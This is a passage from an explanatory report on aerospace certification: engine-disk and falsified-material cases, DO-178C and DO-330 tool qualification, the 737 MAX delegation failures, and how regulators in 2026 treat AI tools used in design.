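The directive that followed, the FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; International Aero Engines, LLC Engines* (2024), went much further and set earlier replacement limits for five kinds of rotating part. Pratt & Whitney's analysis had found a higher risk in every powder part from certain production campaigns, and the parts could fail much sooner than the company had previously calculated. Airlines had 100 flights to replace any part that had already passed the new limits. Parts were exempt if the manufacturer could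 show that their powder dated from before 1 November 2015 or after 1 September 2021.

The exemption suggests that the problem was the powder rather than the disk design. The case therefore differs from that of the United disk, although both failures started at hidden defects. All nickel powder contains some inclusions, but the risk of a harmful one was higher in certain campaigns. A calculation based on good powder would overestimate how long a disk from one of those campaigns could safely stay in service.

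The same analysis affected the older PW2000 engine. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Pratt & Whitney Engines* (2026) requires repeated inspections of turbine parts in 484 engines on US-registered aircraft. The FAA estimates that each inspection costs $425 in labour and that replacing a cracked first-stage disk would cost $730,850. Fourteen of the engines also need a new seal, at a total cost of about $7.2 million.

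New PW2000 disks now go through the same ultrasonic inspection at the factory. Pratt & Whitney told the FAA that all new parts shipped to the company since 1 March 2025 had been inspected this way. Airlines have no access to the factory data, so the FAA lets them rely on the date on the part's release certificate.

### False test records

A certificate is useful only if it is accurate. NASA lost two climate satellites, the Orbiting Carbon Observatory in 2009 and Glory in 2011, when the protective nose covers of their Taurus XL rockets failed to separate. An aluminium joint held the two halves of each cover together, and a small explosive charge was supposed to break it, so the joint's manufacturer and NASA needed to know how strong the aluminium was.

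The aluminium's supplier, Sapa Profiles, later admitted to the US Department of Justice that it had altered tensile test results and given customers false certificates. The formal charge, set out in the *Criminal Information*, covers thousands of results and hundreds of customers between about 1996 and September 2015. NASA concluded that faulty aluminium from the company caused both launch failures, which cost more than $700 million. The company disputes NASA's conclusion, and no court has ruled on it.

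Statistical monitoring can't detect this kind of fraud if the falsified results are the data it uses. In the earlier printing example, a build whose specimens averaged 960 MPa failed because the lower limit was 970 MPa. If an employee had recorded 985 MPa instead, the build would have passed, and the false result would have been added to the data the manufacturer uses to set future limits.

The evidence from the launches was also poor. NASA noted that the board investigating the Glory failure had no physical evidence from the flight. The board relied on telemetry, simulations and tests of other hardware. The original investigators of both failures found that the cover had not separated but could not identify the technical root cause. NASA traced the failures to the aluminium only after several more years of work.

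The company pleaded guilty to mail fraud in 2019 and received three years' probation, according to the Department of Justice's *United States v. Hydro Extrusion Portland, Inc., f/k/a Sapa Profiles, Inc*. It and its parent also agreed to pay $46 million, and NASA excluded the supplier from government contracts. Hydro, which later owned the business, says it invested more than $11 million in automated test equipment to prevent employees from changing results by hand.

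NASA does some testing itself but says it can't retest every component. For widespread fraud, it would not need to. Suppose that a supplier falsifies 5% of its certificates and that a retest always exposes a false one. If a customer retests 60 lots chosen at random, the chance of catching at least one is

1 − 0.95^60 ≈ 95%.

Independent spot checks therefore work much better against widespread fraud than against a defect that occurs in one disk out of 1,000.

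### Use outside the tested range

On 18 March 2025, a home-built Cozy Mk IV light aircraft lost engine power while approaching Gloucestershire Airport in England. It landed short of the runway and hit an antenna array. The accident destroyed the aircraft and left the pilot with minor injuries. The AAIB (2026), Britain's air accident investigator, found that a 3D-printed plastic elbow in the engine's air intake had softened in the heat and collapsed.

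A previous owner had bought the elbow at an airshow in the United States. He understood from the seller that the plastic would start to soften at 105°C. The aircraft's plans included a version made of glass fibre and epoxy that would start to soften at 84°C, so he thought the printed part was good enough. After the accident, investigators tested two samples and found that they started to soften at 52.8°C and 54.0°C. The printed elbow also lacked a short aluminium tube that supported one end of the original design.

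The Light Aircraft Association (LAA) approved the modified fuel system without assessing the elbow, because the owner had left it off the parts list. The aircraft had flown only 37 hours with the modified system when the engine failed. The LAA plans to send its inspectors an alert about printed parts.

No qualified process existed for the elbow, so none had failed. Nobody had tested what temperatures the part could withstand, and the only evidence was what the seller had said about the plastic. A material specification and a simple laboratory test could have exposed the problem before the part flew.

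Qualified products can also fail in conditions nobody tested them for, as the software reused from Ariane 4 did on Ariane 5. Engineers need to check the conditions of use whenever they put an existing part or program, even an unchanged one, in a new product.

### What limited the harm

These cases do not show how often qualified processes fail. They are well known because something went wrong, and nobody has counted the parts that worked. Some evidence suggests that failures are rare, at least for individual types of part. Before the United accident, airlines had reported no cracking problem with that type of fan disk, and some disks had made nearly 18,000 flights.

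NASA has also had success with printed parts. One, a Class A2 part, damps oscillations in the flow of liquid oxygen to the main engines of its Space Launch System rocket. Ely and colleagues report that the part completed 20 engine starts and more than 9,000 seconds of firing after NASA and the engine maker Aerojet Rocketdyne qualified the part and its process. This is good evidence for that part, although 20 starts could not reveal a defect as rare as the one in the United disk.

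Parts with good service records can also contain hidden flaws. After the United accident, GE recalled six disks that, according to its records, came from the same batch of titanium. One contained hard alpha similar to the flaw that had caused the crash, with microcracks that had not yet grown into a fatigue crack. Before inspection, that disk had seemed as reliable as the others.

Monitoring in service limited the damage from the contaminated powder. Pratt & Whitney investigated the 2020 failure, looked for other parts that might have the same defect, and kept revising its estimate of the risk, so airlines could inspect or replace suspect parts before they broke. However, the FAA had to withdraw one proposed directive because a mistake would have left some turbine parts in service for much too long. Delta Air Lines also told the FAA that some PW2000 parts had failed an ultrasonic inspection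 and then passed when inspectors repeated it.

The recall depended on knowing which powder had gone into each part. Pratt & Whitney could use its production records to list serial numbers from outside the suspect period, so the FAA could exempt those parts. GE's records for the United disk were much worse. They listed two disks with the same serial number, and chemical tests suggested that disks supposedly made from one batch of titanium might have come from at least two. Investigators could not determine which disks came from which batch, and they warned that a recall based on those serial numbers might leave dangerous disks in service.

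## How do current rules treat safety-critical software and the tools that write it?

Airborne software also depends on good records. Engineers record which requirement each piece of code implements and which tests checked it. They don't need to know which batch a copy came from, because copies of a program do not vary as engine disks do. The main standard for airborne software is DO-178C, which the standards bodies RTCA and EUROCAE completed in 2011. Authorities such as the FAA accept it as one way to show that software meets their rules.

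DO-178C demands more evidence about each product than its common label, "process standard," suggests. A team must show that each new program meets its own requirements, mostly by reviewing and testing that program, no matter how many good programs the team has already written. By contrast, a manufacturer with a qualified printing process can design many brackets from the same database of material properties.

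### What DO-178C requires

Engineers first do a safety assessment, outside DO-178C, to find the worst effect that malfunctioning software could have on the aircraft. They then assign the software a level from A to E. The table shows the levels, with typical examples from *Explaining DO-178C* (2026) in Aerospace Testing International. An objective is something the team must show, for example that the source code complies with its requirements. Structural coverage measures how much of the code the tests have exercised.

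| Level | Worst effect | Example | Objectives | Structural coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | Flight controls | 71 | Statements, decisions and individual conditions |
| B | Hazardous | Brakes | 69 | Statements and decisions |
| C | Major | Flight management | 62 | Statements |
| D | Minor | Maintenance recorder | 26 | None |
| E | No safety effect | In-flight entertainment | 0 | None |

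The team writes requirements in layers. For the valve function, a system requirement might limit the valve to 80% of full opening. A high-level requirement describes what the software does when a command exceeds that limit. A low-level requirement gives the exact comparison and output, in enough detail for a programmer to write the code without further information. Trace records link each layer to the next, so a reviewer can look for requirements that were never implemented and code that doesn't trace to any requirement.

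*Explicate '78* (Holloway and Graydon, 2018), a NASA report for the FAA, reconstructs the argument that DO-178C implies but never states in full. At Level D, the high-level requirements must be accurate, consistent and traceable to the system requirements. The finished program must meet those high-level requirements, handle abnormal inputs and work on the computer that will run it. Level C adds checks on the low-level requirements, the software architecture and the source code. Level B requires someone other than the author to do many of the checks, and Level A requires this for more of them.

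Testers write tests from the requirements rather than from the code. If the requirement limits the valve to 80% but the code wrongly limits it to 85%, a tester who works from the code might expect 85% and miss the error.

DO-178C suggests activities for meeting its objectives, but a team may use others if the certification authority agrees. The standard does not require a person to write the code.

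The standard addresses correctness and leaves safety largely to the separate assessment. Holloway and Graydon explain that this is reasonable only if the requirements contain everything needed for safety. They found no objective that specifically calls for showing that the high-level requirements are complete. If the pipe downstream of the valve can handle only 60%, a team could meet every objective with a function that correctly implements an 80% limit.

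### What structural coverage measures

Suppose the function must also close the valve when the pressure is high and the pressure sensor is working. By mistake, the code says "or" instead of "and". There are four possible tests:

| Test | Pressure high? | Sensor working? | Required result | Result of the faulty code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | Close | Close |
| 2 | Yes | No | Leave open | Close |
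| 3 | No | Yes | Leave open | Close |
| 4 | No | No | Leave open | Leave open |

Test 1 runs every statement, which is enough for statement coverage. Tests 1 and 4 together make the decision true once and false once, which provides the decision coverage that Level B adds. The faulty code passes both tests.

Level A also requires modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), which means showing that each condition can change the result by itself. For a correct "and", engineers need tests 1, 2 and 3. Tests 1 and 3 differ only in the pressure, and tests 1 and 2 differ only in the sensor. Coverage tools measure the code as written, so for the faulty "or" they would require tests 2, 3 and 4 instead. Either set exposes the mistake, because both include tests 2 and 3, which the faulty code fails.

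Testing every combination would also work, but the number of tests doubles with each added condition. *Beyond Decision Coverage* gives the example of a decision with ten conditions, which has 1,024 combinations. MC/DC may need as few as 11 tests. NASA's software handbook recommends MC/DC where testing every combination is impractical.

Full coverage does not mean that the code is correct. Suppose a function should reduce any command above 80% to 80%, but the code only does this for commands above 85%. Tests at 50% and 100% exercise both outcomes and pass, yet a command of 83% is not reduced. Only a test between 80% and 85% would reveal the error, and testers would choose one because the requirement sets the limit at 80%. Coverage shows only which existing code the tests missed, so it can't reveal that required code was never written.

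### Why an assurance level is not a failure rate

Rapita Systems' *Introduction to DO-178C* explains that the levels set how much work goes into finding and removing design errors, and that engineers have no agreed way to calculate a failure rate for these errors.

The severity of a failure condition determines both the software level and a target failure rate for the condition as a whole. Tables such as the one in Rapita Systems' *DO-178C Guidance* list this rate beside each level. For Level A, it is less than one failure in a billion hours, but a team that meets all 71 objectives has not measured how often its software will fail. Holloway and Graydon found that the differences between Levels A and B all concern confidence. Level A requires stronger evidence that the software is correct, but nobody has established how many fewer errors result.

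### When a software tool needs qualification

Tool qualification provides evidence that a team can trust a software tool whose output nobody otherwise checks. DO-330, a companion to DO-178C, describes how to qualify a tool. According to the Forum for Aeronautical Software's *Tool Qualification Impacts* (2020), a tool needs qualification if a team uses it to eliminate, reduce or automate work that DO-178C requires, without verifying the tool's output. Qualification applies only to the tool's use on one system, so a vendor cannot get a tool approved once for every project.

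DO-178C sorts tools by the harm they could do:

- **Criterion 1:** The tool's output becomes part of the airborne software, so the tool could introduce an error.
- **Criterion 2:** The tool could only miss an error, but the team also relies on its results to drop other verification or development work.
- **Criterion 3:** The tool could only miss an error, and the team relies on it for nothing beyond the check it performs.

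For example, an analysis program that looks for possible divisions by zero falls under criterion 3 if it replaces only a manual search for them. Criterion 2 applies if the team also drops some tests of abnormal inputs because the program found nothing. *DO-330/ED-215 Benefits of the New Tool Qualification Document* (Pothon, 2013) explains that DO-178C relies on several successive checks to catch errors, and a criterion 2 tool removes one of them.

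The criterion and the software level together determine the tool qualification level (TQL), as LDRA's *DO 330 Test Tool Qualification Technical Briefing* sets out:

| Criterion | Level A software | Level B software | Level C software | Level D software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | TQL-1 | TQL-2 | TQL-3 | TQL-4 |
| 2 | TQL-4 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
| 3 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

TQL-1 has 76 objectives and requires nearly as much work as Level A software. TQL-5, which covers most qualified tools, has 14 objectives and requires no evidence about how the tool was developed.

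Suppose an AI generator writes the valve function for a Level A system. If engineers verify the code exactly as they would verify a colleague's, the generator needs no qualification. Under the same rule, most projects don't have to qualify their compilers, because tests of the finished program also check the compiler's output. If the team skips the source code review because it trusts the generator, criterion 1 applies and the generator must be qualified to TQL-1.

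If an AI model instead reviews the code in place of an engineer, it would need only TQL-5, or TQL-4 if its results also justify dropping other checks. Even at TQL-5, the team has to state what the tool must do and show that it does so in normal use. This is manageable for a program that enforces one coding rule, but testing an AI reviewer would be much harder if the team claims that it finds every place where the code departs from its requirements.

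The checks also need to be independent of the generator. A model might misread "80% of full opening" as 80% of the current opening and repeat the error in both the code and its test. For cases where one tool checks another, Pothon describes guidance that suggests separate teams, separate development or different technical approaches. Two AI models trained on much the same text may not differ enough to be independent.

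*Culture Clashes* (Thomas and Wagner, 2026), a paper for the engineering society SAE, analyses the use of language models throughout safety engineering. It concludes that the models can be very useful but are a significant source of risk without safeguards. It classifies each use by its possible impact, how much the model does on its own and how well people can observe what it produces. It warns against both rejecting the tools without good reason and relying on them too much. Over-reliance would undermine the exemption for verified output, because an engineer who has reviewed fifty correct generated functions may read the next one less carefully, and the signed review record would look the same.

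Standards for other industries use similar reasoning. Under ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, engineers ask whether a faulty tool could introduce or miss an error, and how likely they are to prevent or detect such an error. The answers determine the tool's confidence level, from TCL1 to TCL3. A code generator can be TCL1, which requires no qualification, if later checks are very likely to catch its mistakes.

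IEC 61508 classifies tools by what they do. A text editor is T1, a test tool is T2, and a compiler is T3 because its output contributes to the executable program. For a T3 tool, the team needs either evidence that it conforms to its specification or documentation, or effective measures to control the faults it could cause. An editor with an AI assistant that writes code would presumably move from T1 to T3.

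### What made conventional code generators qualifiable

Pothon calls code generators and similar tools that produce configuration data the main, and perhaps only, examples of criterion 1 tools. *Qualified Code Generation Backend for TASTE* describes one such generator, AdaCore's QGen, which translates models from Simulink and Stateflow, two graphical modelling programs, into restricted versions of Ada or C. For instance, it turns a block that limits a signal to 80 into code that replaces any larger value with 80.

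A generator like this can be qualified because its developer can write down every translation rule. According to Pothon, the developer puts the rules in the tool's requirements, reviews them for correctness and tests whether the tool follows them. This provides evidence that the code matches the model, but not that the model is right. If an engineer enters 80 in the model where the pipe needs 60, the generated code will also use 80.

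In return, a team can skip much of the source code verification. It still has to analyse each program's running time and memory use, and confirm that the tool processed every input file. In one scenario in DO-330's supporting guidance, tests on a representative set of models during tool qualification can replace some of the tests the team would otherwise repeat for every program. This is the closest that DO-178C and DO-330 come to process qualification.

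Qualifying a code generator is expensive. AdaCore's *TQL 1 Qualification of a Model Based Code Generator* (2016) describes a tool with about 50,000 handwritten lines of code and another 50,000 generated automatically. At the paper's suggested cost of $50 a line, the handwritten half alone would cost $2.5 million.

The tools used to build the generator may need qualification too. The Forum for Aeronautical Software confirms that this applies to a tool at TQL-1 to TQL-4 if nobody verifies the output of the tools used to build it. For an AI generator, the rule could extend to the software that trained it. That software produces billions of numerical weights, which no reviewer could check one by one against a requirement.

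The C compiler CompCert has stronger evidence behind it than tests. Xavier Leroy and colleagues mathematically defined what C programs and machine instructions do, then wrote a computer-checked proof that the compiler preserves the behaviour of any program to which the C definition gives a meaning. In 2011, Xuejun Yang and colleagues at the University of Utah reported finding more than 325 bugs in C compilers by using randomly generated programs. All the errors they found in CompCert were in parts that the proof did not cover.

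CompCert also contains a component that nobody has proved correct. It chooses which values the processor should keep in its registers, its fastest storage. A checker that has been proved correct examines each proposal, and the compiler rejects any that are wrong. The developers can use this component without trusting its choices because they have an exact definition of an acceptable answer.

These conventional tools all have a defined input language, a specification of the correct output for each valid input, and repeatable behaviour. A language model does not have a defined input language by default. It accepts ordinary English, and a phrase such as "limit the valve to 80%" does not specify what to do with a negative command or a missing sensor reading. A team could define the input language by accepting only requirements written in a formal language.

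The second feature is harder to provide because nobody can list the rules by which a language model turns requirements into code. From TQL-4 upwards, the tool's requirements must describe all its functions. A team can still specify what a particular program must do and check the result, as CompCert does with its register choices. This would verify the program directly, so the team would not need to qualify the generator.

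Repeatability is the easiest property to achieve. A language model can return the same text for the same prompt if its weights, software, hardware and random choices are fixed. But repeatability is weaker evidence of reliability for a language model than for a conventional code generator. Once engineers have verified a conventional generator's rule for a Simulink block, they can reasonably expect the tool to apply it wherever that block appears. A language model may handle one prompt correctly every time and still mishandle a slightly different one.

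Updating a language model would also cause problems. Pothon explains that a team can reuse a qualified tool without further work only if, among other things, its version, requirements and operating environment are unchanged. If the tool itself changes, the team has to work out what to verify again. For a conventional generator, that might be the few translation rules that changed, but retraining a language model can change its response to any prompt.

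### Does following a process make software safe?

Supporters of DO-178C point to aviation's safety record. In Aerospace Testing International, Andrew Longhurst, who heads a company specialising in high-integrity software, calls the standard's effect on safety incontrovertible, but acknowledges that nobody can measure how many lives it has saved.

Graydon and Holloway, in *Planning the Unplanned Experiment*, agree that aviation software has an excellent safety record but argue that this does not show that the standards work. The developers' carefulness might explain both why they follow the standard and why their software is safe. Nobody has measured how closely following the standard correlates with safety, and doing so would be difficult because serious failures are rare, standards change and some assessors are more lenient than others. An approach that worked for older systems may work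 less well for more complex or autonomous ones.

A second criticism is that a team can meet objectives such as reviewing its requirements and achieving the specified coverage without directly measuring how safe the software is. Holloway and Graydon found many places where neither DO-178C nor its supporting material explains why meeting a group of objectives is sufficient.

Defenders can reply that no single check has to be sufficient. Graydon and Holloway describe a view of certification as a series of filters, each of which may catch errors the others miss. A standard might also teach good practice, keep out incompetent developers or give an authority the power to insist on improvements. These effects are plausible, but the available evidence does not show how much each contributes to safety.

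The uncertainty matters more when teams change how they write software. Rushby (2016) argued that it is hard to predict how well DO-178B, the previous version, will work in new circumstances because nobody really knows why it worked. Several participants in a workshop that Graydon and Holloway organised thought the best teams would build acceptably safe software even without a standard. If those teams' care and understanding explain much of the safety record, a team that hands its programming to an AI generator could meet the same objectives and still lose part of what kept earlier software safe.

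The tests and reviews would still provide evidence about the program, whether a person or an AI wrote it. For example, a test near a valve limit would reveal that the limit was incorrect. The case is weaker in assuming that the errors they miss will resemble those that human programmers make.

Even an AI generator that implemented every requirement perfectly would not prevent problems caused by faulty requirements. Graydon and Holloway cite some evidence that mistakes in requirements cause more trouble than mistakes in implementing them, and Rushby attributes several incidents to faulty software requirements.

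### The Overarching Properties

An alternative is to specify what must be true of the finished product and let the applicant argue why it is true. A working group with FAA and NASA involvement developed three Overarching Properties for this purpose. The labels are only for convenience, as Daw and Holloway point out, so the definitions matter:

- **Intent:** The defined intended behaviour is correct and complete with respect to the desired behaviour. The 80% valve limit fails this test if the pipe can only handle 60%.
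- **Correctness:** The implementation is correct with respect to the defined intended behaviour, under foreseeable operating conditions. Code that lets an 83% command through fails.
- **Innocuity:** Any part of the implementation that the defined behaviour does not require has no unacceptable impact. An AI generator might add an unrequested logging routine that eventually fills the computer's memory.

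*Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, 2026) applies the properties to a hypothetical Level A system. The FAA sponsored the research, but the report is not FAA policy. In the example, three cameras each feed a neural network that estimates the aircraft's position and heading relative to the runway centreline after touchdown. The flight management system uses the three estimates to steer.

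The researchers considered an existing network trained on 179,327 simulated images. In tests, its error was roughly four to six times as large on night images as on images from the other conditions. Such a network will sometimes give a wrong answer even when it works as designed, so the researchers treat any output that could contribute to a dangerous failure as a failure condition.

Innocuity was the hardest property to show because engineers can't always tell which parts of a network correspond to which requirements. The researchers instead require a list of possible failures and a mitigation for each, either in the network component or in the systems that receive its output. For example, the flight management system must announce a failure if all three estimates disagree for ten consecutive cycles.

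The three-way comparison would not catch a mistake that all three networks make. Ariane 5's two units had a similar weakness because they ran identical software. The researchers describe the comparison as only a simple example. They acknowledge that it is hard to prove the list of failures complete, and that nobody has settled how to assign failure probabilities to such networks or test whether their data represent real conditions.

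An AI-written valve function would avoid much of this difficulty, because engineers can trace each line to a requirement and remove any line that has none. The properties apply whether a human or an AI wrote the code, but the applicant still has to find evidence for them. Paul and colleagues prescribe no particular method, and they expect applicants to use either the properties or existing standards such as DO-178C for conventional software in the same aircraft.

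## What do regulators require of organisations that design with AI?

Aviation authorities already place some trust in the source of a design by approving the organisation that employs the designers and letting it check much of its own work. This is the closest legal precedent for approving an AI generator, but every new design from an approved organisation must still comply with the safety rules.

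### How authorities approve design organisations

In the European Union, a company that wants to certify an airliner normally needs a design organisation approval from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA). The company must show that it has competent staff, clear responsibilities and a design assurance system, which is a set of procedures for controlling its design work. The approval covers only certain products and kinds of work, so a company approved to design cabin interiors can't use it to certify a wing.

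The system must include an independent checking function, so an engineer who prepares a calculation or test report to show compliance may not also verify it. For the bracket, one engineer might calculate the stresses. A second, called a compliance verification engineer, then checks that the loads, material values and method satisfy the rule, and signs the document. The checker works for the same employer as the author and may be in the same team. Other staff audit whether people follow the procedures and whether the procedures are adequate. Finally, the head of the design organisation declares to EASA that the product complies.

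In return, the organisation can classify changes to a design as major or minor and approve the minor ones itself. On larger projects, EASA decides which compliance evidence to examine. It examines more if the design is novel or complex or if a failure would be serious, and less if the organisation has performed well before.

The FAA instead delegates its own authority. Under Organization Designation Authorization (ODA), which it introduced in 2005, a manufacturer selects and pays employees called unit members, who make findings on the FAA's behalf. A European checker acts for the company rather than the regulator, but people in either role may have to delay a project that their employer wants to finish.

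### How the Boeing 737 MAX passed

Boeing had an ODA when it developed the 737 MAX. Two of these aircraft crashed, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. Both accidents involved the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that pushed the nose down when the wing met the air at too steep an angle. MCAS used one angle sensor at a time. In each accident that sensor gave a false high reading, so MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down.

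Boeing assumed that pilots would recognise a mistaken MCAS activation and quickly counteract it, so it classed the failure, in normal flight, as "major", two categories below catastrophic. The ban on catastrophic single failures therefore did not apply, and a design that depended on one sensor could pass.

The NTSB reported in 2019 that Boeing had tested this assumption in a simulator by moving the horizontal stabiliser as MCAS would. But the tests did not include the false sensor reading that could cause the movement. In the accidents, that reading also set off a stall warning and alerts about airspeed and altitude, so the crews had to deal with several apparent problems at once.

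Boeing had some evidence that its assessment was wrong to assume pilots would respond in about four seconds. A committee of the US House of Representatives reported in 2020 that one of the company's test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator in 2012 and had judged the result catastrophic. The committee found that some Boeing employees authorised to represent the FAA knew about the test, but found no evidence that anyone had told the agency.

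The FAA also lacked complete information about MCAS. During development, Boeing raised the limit on a single MCAS stabiliser movement from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees. In 2019, a review team from several countries' aviation authorities concluded that information about MCAS was scattered across documents, and that FAA specialists would probably have examined the system more closely if they had known the details.

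A second engineer could have checked Boeing's failure calculations and found every number correct, because the mistake was in an assumption behind the calculations. Likewise, if an engineer gives an AI generator too low a load for the tank bracket, a checker who uses the same figure will approve the result.

Congress responded with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020. For airliners and other transport aeroplanes, the law made several changes:

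- The FAA may not delegate findings on a critical design feature until it has reviewed and validated the underlying assumptions about human behaviour.
- Manufacturers must tell the FAA about safety-critical systems, including those that act without a pilot's command, and face penalties for knowingly hiding information.
- The FAA must approve the people whom a manufacturer selects as unit members.
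- Managers who interfere with unit members' work can face civil penalties.

The law kept delegation but required the FAA to examine one kind of assumption before relying on the company's conclusions. It also created an expert panel, which reported in February 2024 that Boeing's restructuring of its ODA had reduced the opportunities for retaliation against unit members, but that some remained, particularly over pay.

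### The FDA's attempt to approve software developers

The FDA tried to go further with medical software in 2017, when it began a pilot programme called Pre-Cert with nine companies, including Apple, Fitbit, Roche and Samsung. The FDA would assess a company's culture and performance in five areas: patient safety, product quality, clinical responsibility, cybersecurity and readiness to act on problems early. A company that did well could sell some lower-risk software without prior FDA review and get a shorter review for riskier products. The FDA planned to check the results with data from real use.

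The FDA's Software Precertification pilot came closer than any aviation scheme to qualifying the source of a design. If it had worked, a company's record would have replaced part of the evidence about each new product. In 2018, three US senators questioned whether the FDA had the legal power to do this and asked how it would measure a company's excellence.

The FDA ended the pilot in September 2022. Its final report concluded that the approach would need new legislation. Under existing law, the agency could test it only on products that still went through an ordinary review, and only a few companies and devices could take part. The pilot therefore produced too little data to show whether companies with good scores go on to make safer software.

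### Approving changes in advance

A few months later, Congress gave the FDA a narrower power, to approve a predetermined change control plan submitted with a device. Once the plan is approved, the manufacturer can make the changes it describes without seeking approval again. Under FDA guidance for AI-enabled devices, finalised in December 2024, the plan should include a description of the planned changes, a protocol for making and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks.

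Suppose a company sells software that detects an irregular heartbeat, and plans to retrain it on data from a new sensor. The plan might require the retrained version to detect at least 95% of known cases in a test set never used for training. The company could then sell a version that detects 96% and meets the plan's other limits, but not one that detects 94%. It also couldn't sell a version that diagnoses a different disease, because the plan doesn't cover that change.

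Pre-Cert would have relied on a company's general ability to make good products, whereas a change control plan relies on testing each new version against limits the FDA has already accepted. Such a plan resembles a frozen printing process with a permitted range for each setting.

The same idea could suit some AI-generated designs. An authority might agree in advance that a generator may vary the thickness of a bracket's ribs between 3 and 6 millimetres, as long as each version passes a specified stress analysis. However, the FDA's guidance covers AI in the device, and no equivalent exists for brackets. The plan would be much harder to write if the generator could choose any shape.

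### What the AI documents cover in December 2026

The rules that aviation bodies are writing for AI mostly cover models that run in an aircraft or support its operation. The AI-generated bracket and valve function contain no AI model when they enter service. The table shows how the main documents treat this difference.

| Document | Status | AI in the product or operation | AI as a design or coding tool |
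|---|---|---|---|
| EASA's NPA 2025-07 | Proposal | Yes | Not its focus |
| EASA's Concept Paper, Issue 03 | Proposed guidance | Yes | Not its focus |
| FAA's AI safety roadmap | Published plan | Yes, its main purpose | Briefly, mostly as a research topic |
| SAE ARP6983 / EUROCAE ED-324 | Draft standard | Yes, for machine learning | No |

EASA published NPA 2025-07, a notice of proposed amendment, on 10 November 2025. EASA describes it as a set of detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, written in response to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, reports that the proposal sets general standards for AI that assists people or works with them. The public comment period closed in March 2026, and EASA had not yet published its responses by September. A second proposal will adapt the standards to individual fields of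 aviation.

That second proposal could affect companies that design with AI. EASA's terms of reference for the rulemaking, *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, list holders of design organisation approvals among the affected parties, and EASA intends to amend the regulation that governs those approvals. But Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap* shows "Trustworthy AI tools" as a strand of work separate from the rulemaking.

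The rulemaking builds on EASA's March 2024 concept paper, *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*. According to this paper, a company may have to change almost all its design procedures before it can certify a product that contains AI. It would need new ways to show compliance, keep records of data, supervise suppliers and decide which design changes are major. It would also have to apply to EASA for a significant change to its design assurance system before applying to certify the product.

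According to the paper, EASA will at first reject machine learning in airborne items at the two highest assurance levels, A and B, because experience is limited and some methods of showing compliance do not exist yet. The restriction applies to items that contain a machine-learning model, so it would bar a neural network from deciding how far to open a critical valve. As the paper words it, the restriction does not extend to ordinary code that an AI generator wrote for the same valve.

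The next version of the paper, Proposed Issue 03, came out in June 2026. It adds reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, and symbolic AI, which reasons with explicit rules or knowledge (EASA, 2026). It also covers advanced automation, where the human user may be remote or absent. These additions all extend the guidance for AI in operation.

EASA's clearest statement about AI tools is a paper it presented to Asian and Pacific aviation authorities in September 2026. In it, EASA (2026) recommends that each field of aviation use a risk-based test to decide whether an approved organisation has to qualify an AI tool. Tools may not need qualification if their outputs are "fully and independently verified". If people rely on an output for safety without such verification, the organisation should qualify the tool to a level that matches the risk.

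This is close to how DO-178C already treats software tools. It would extend the same reasoning to other work, such as using an AI generator to calculate stresses or draft a maintenance procedure. The paper describes what a framework should contain but creates no new obligations. It doesn't explain how an organisation could qualify a language model, or what counts as full verification of a shape or a calculation.

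The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, published in July 2024, is mainly a plan for finding ways to show that AI in aircraft is safe. It separates "learned" AI, which stays fixed in service, from "learning" AI, which continues to change, and gives learning AI a lower priority. An AI generator that produces a finished design before use belongs in neither category.

The FAA's roadmap includes a section on using AI during development. The FAA acknowledges that its existing rules were not written for this use, but considers them general enough to apply. Companies remain responsible for their products and for showing compliance "regardless of how those artifacts are created". The FAA also warns that AI-generated content can be misleading or entirely false.

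The agency nevertheless gives high priority to research on using language models to write software, test it and trace requirements. People make mistakes in this work too, and the agency thinks the models might eventually do it with more assurance than people can. It also planned a policy statement telling applicants to disclose early if they intend to use AI in their systems or to develop documents, with a draft due by the end of 2024. Such a rule would cover some uses of AI generators that the technical standards leave out.

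The third effort is a joint standard, which SAE calls ARP6983 and EUROCAE calls ED-324. Its title limits it to aeronautical systems and equipment "implemented with Machine Learning", so it will not cover how to approve a bracket that an AI model designed. In August 2025, SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) aimed to publish it in June 2026, but EUROCAE's *WG-114* still lists it as a draft, with a target date of 31 December 2026.

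Outside aviation, at least one draft standard addresses AI tools. ELISA (2026), a project on using the Linux operating system in safety-critical products, notes that the unfinished draft of ISO 22440, on functional safety and AI systems, has an appendix on classifying and qualifying these tools.

A company that designs with AI in December 2026 therefore has to rely mostly on the ordinary rules for its product. Those rules require, for example, that a bracket be strong enough and that code meet its requirements. They don't forbid AI generators, but a company gets no credit for using a good one.

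### Who signs for an AI-generated design?

An AI generator cannot hold an approval or sign a declaration. The FAA insists on treating AI as a computer or an algorithm because describing it as a person could make it unclear who is responsible. It says that AI "is not accountable for anything" and that the designer is accountable unless the law assigns the duty to someone else.

US rules require the applicant for a type certificate to show compliance and to certify in writing that it has done so. In Europe, the head of the design organisation makes a declaration with a similar purpose. Responsibility for these statements does not pass to the company that trained the AI model. If the model's output used the wrong load for a bracket, the applicant has still made a false statement about that bracket, even if innocently.

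If an engineer writes the instructions for an AI generator that produces a stress calculation, the safer approach is to count the engineer as the calculation's author and ask a second person to check it. Although the engineer did not write the calculation, they chose the loads and will probably repeat any misunderstanding in them when reviewing it. The European rule on independent checking dates from before such tools, but its purpose is to have someone else look at the work.

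Civil liability also stays mainly with the manufacturer. The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and treats software, including AI, as a product. Someone injured by a defective product does not have to prove that the manufacturer was careless. It is less clear whether the injured person could also claim against the developer of an AI generator that helped design the product but is not part of it.

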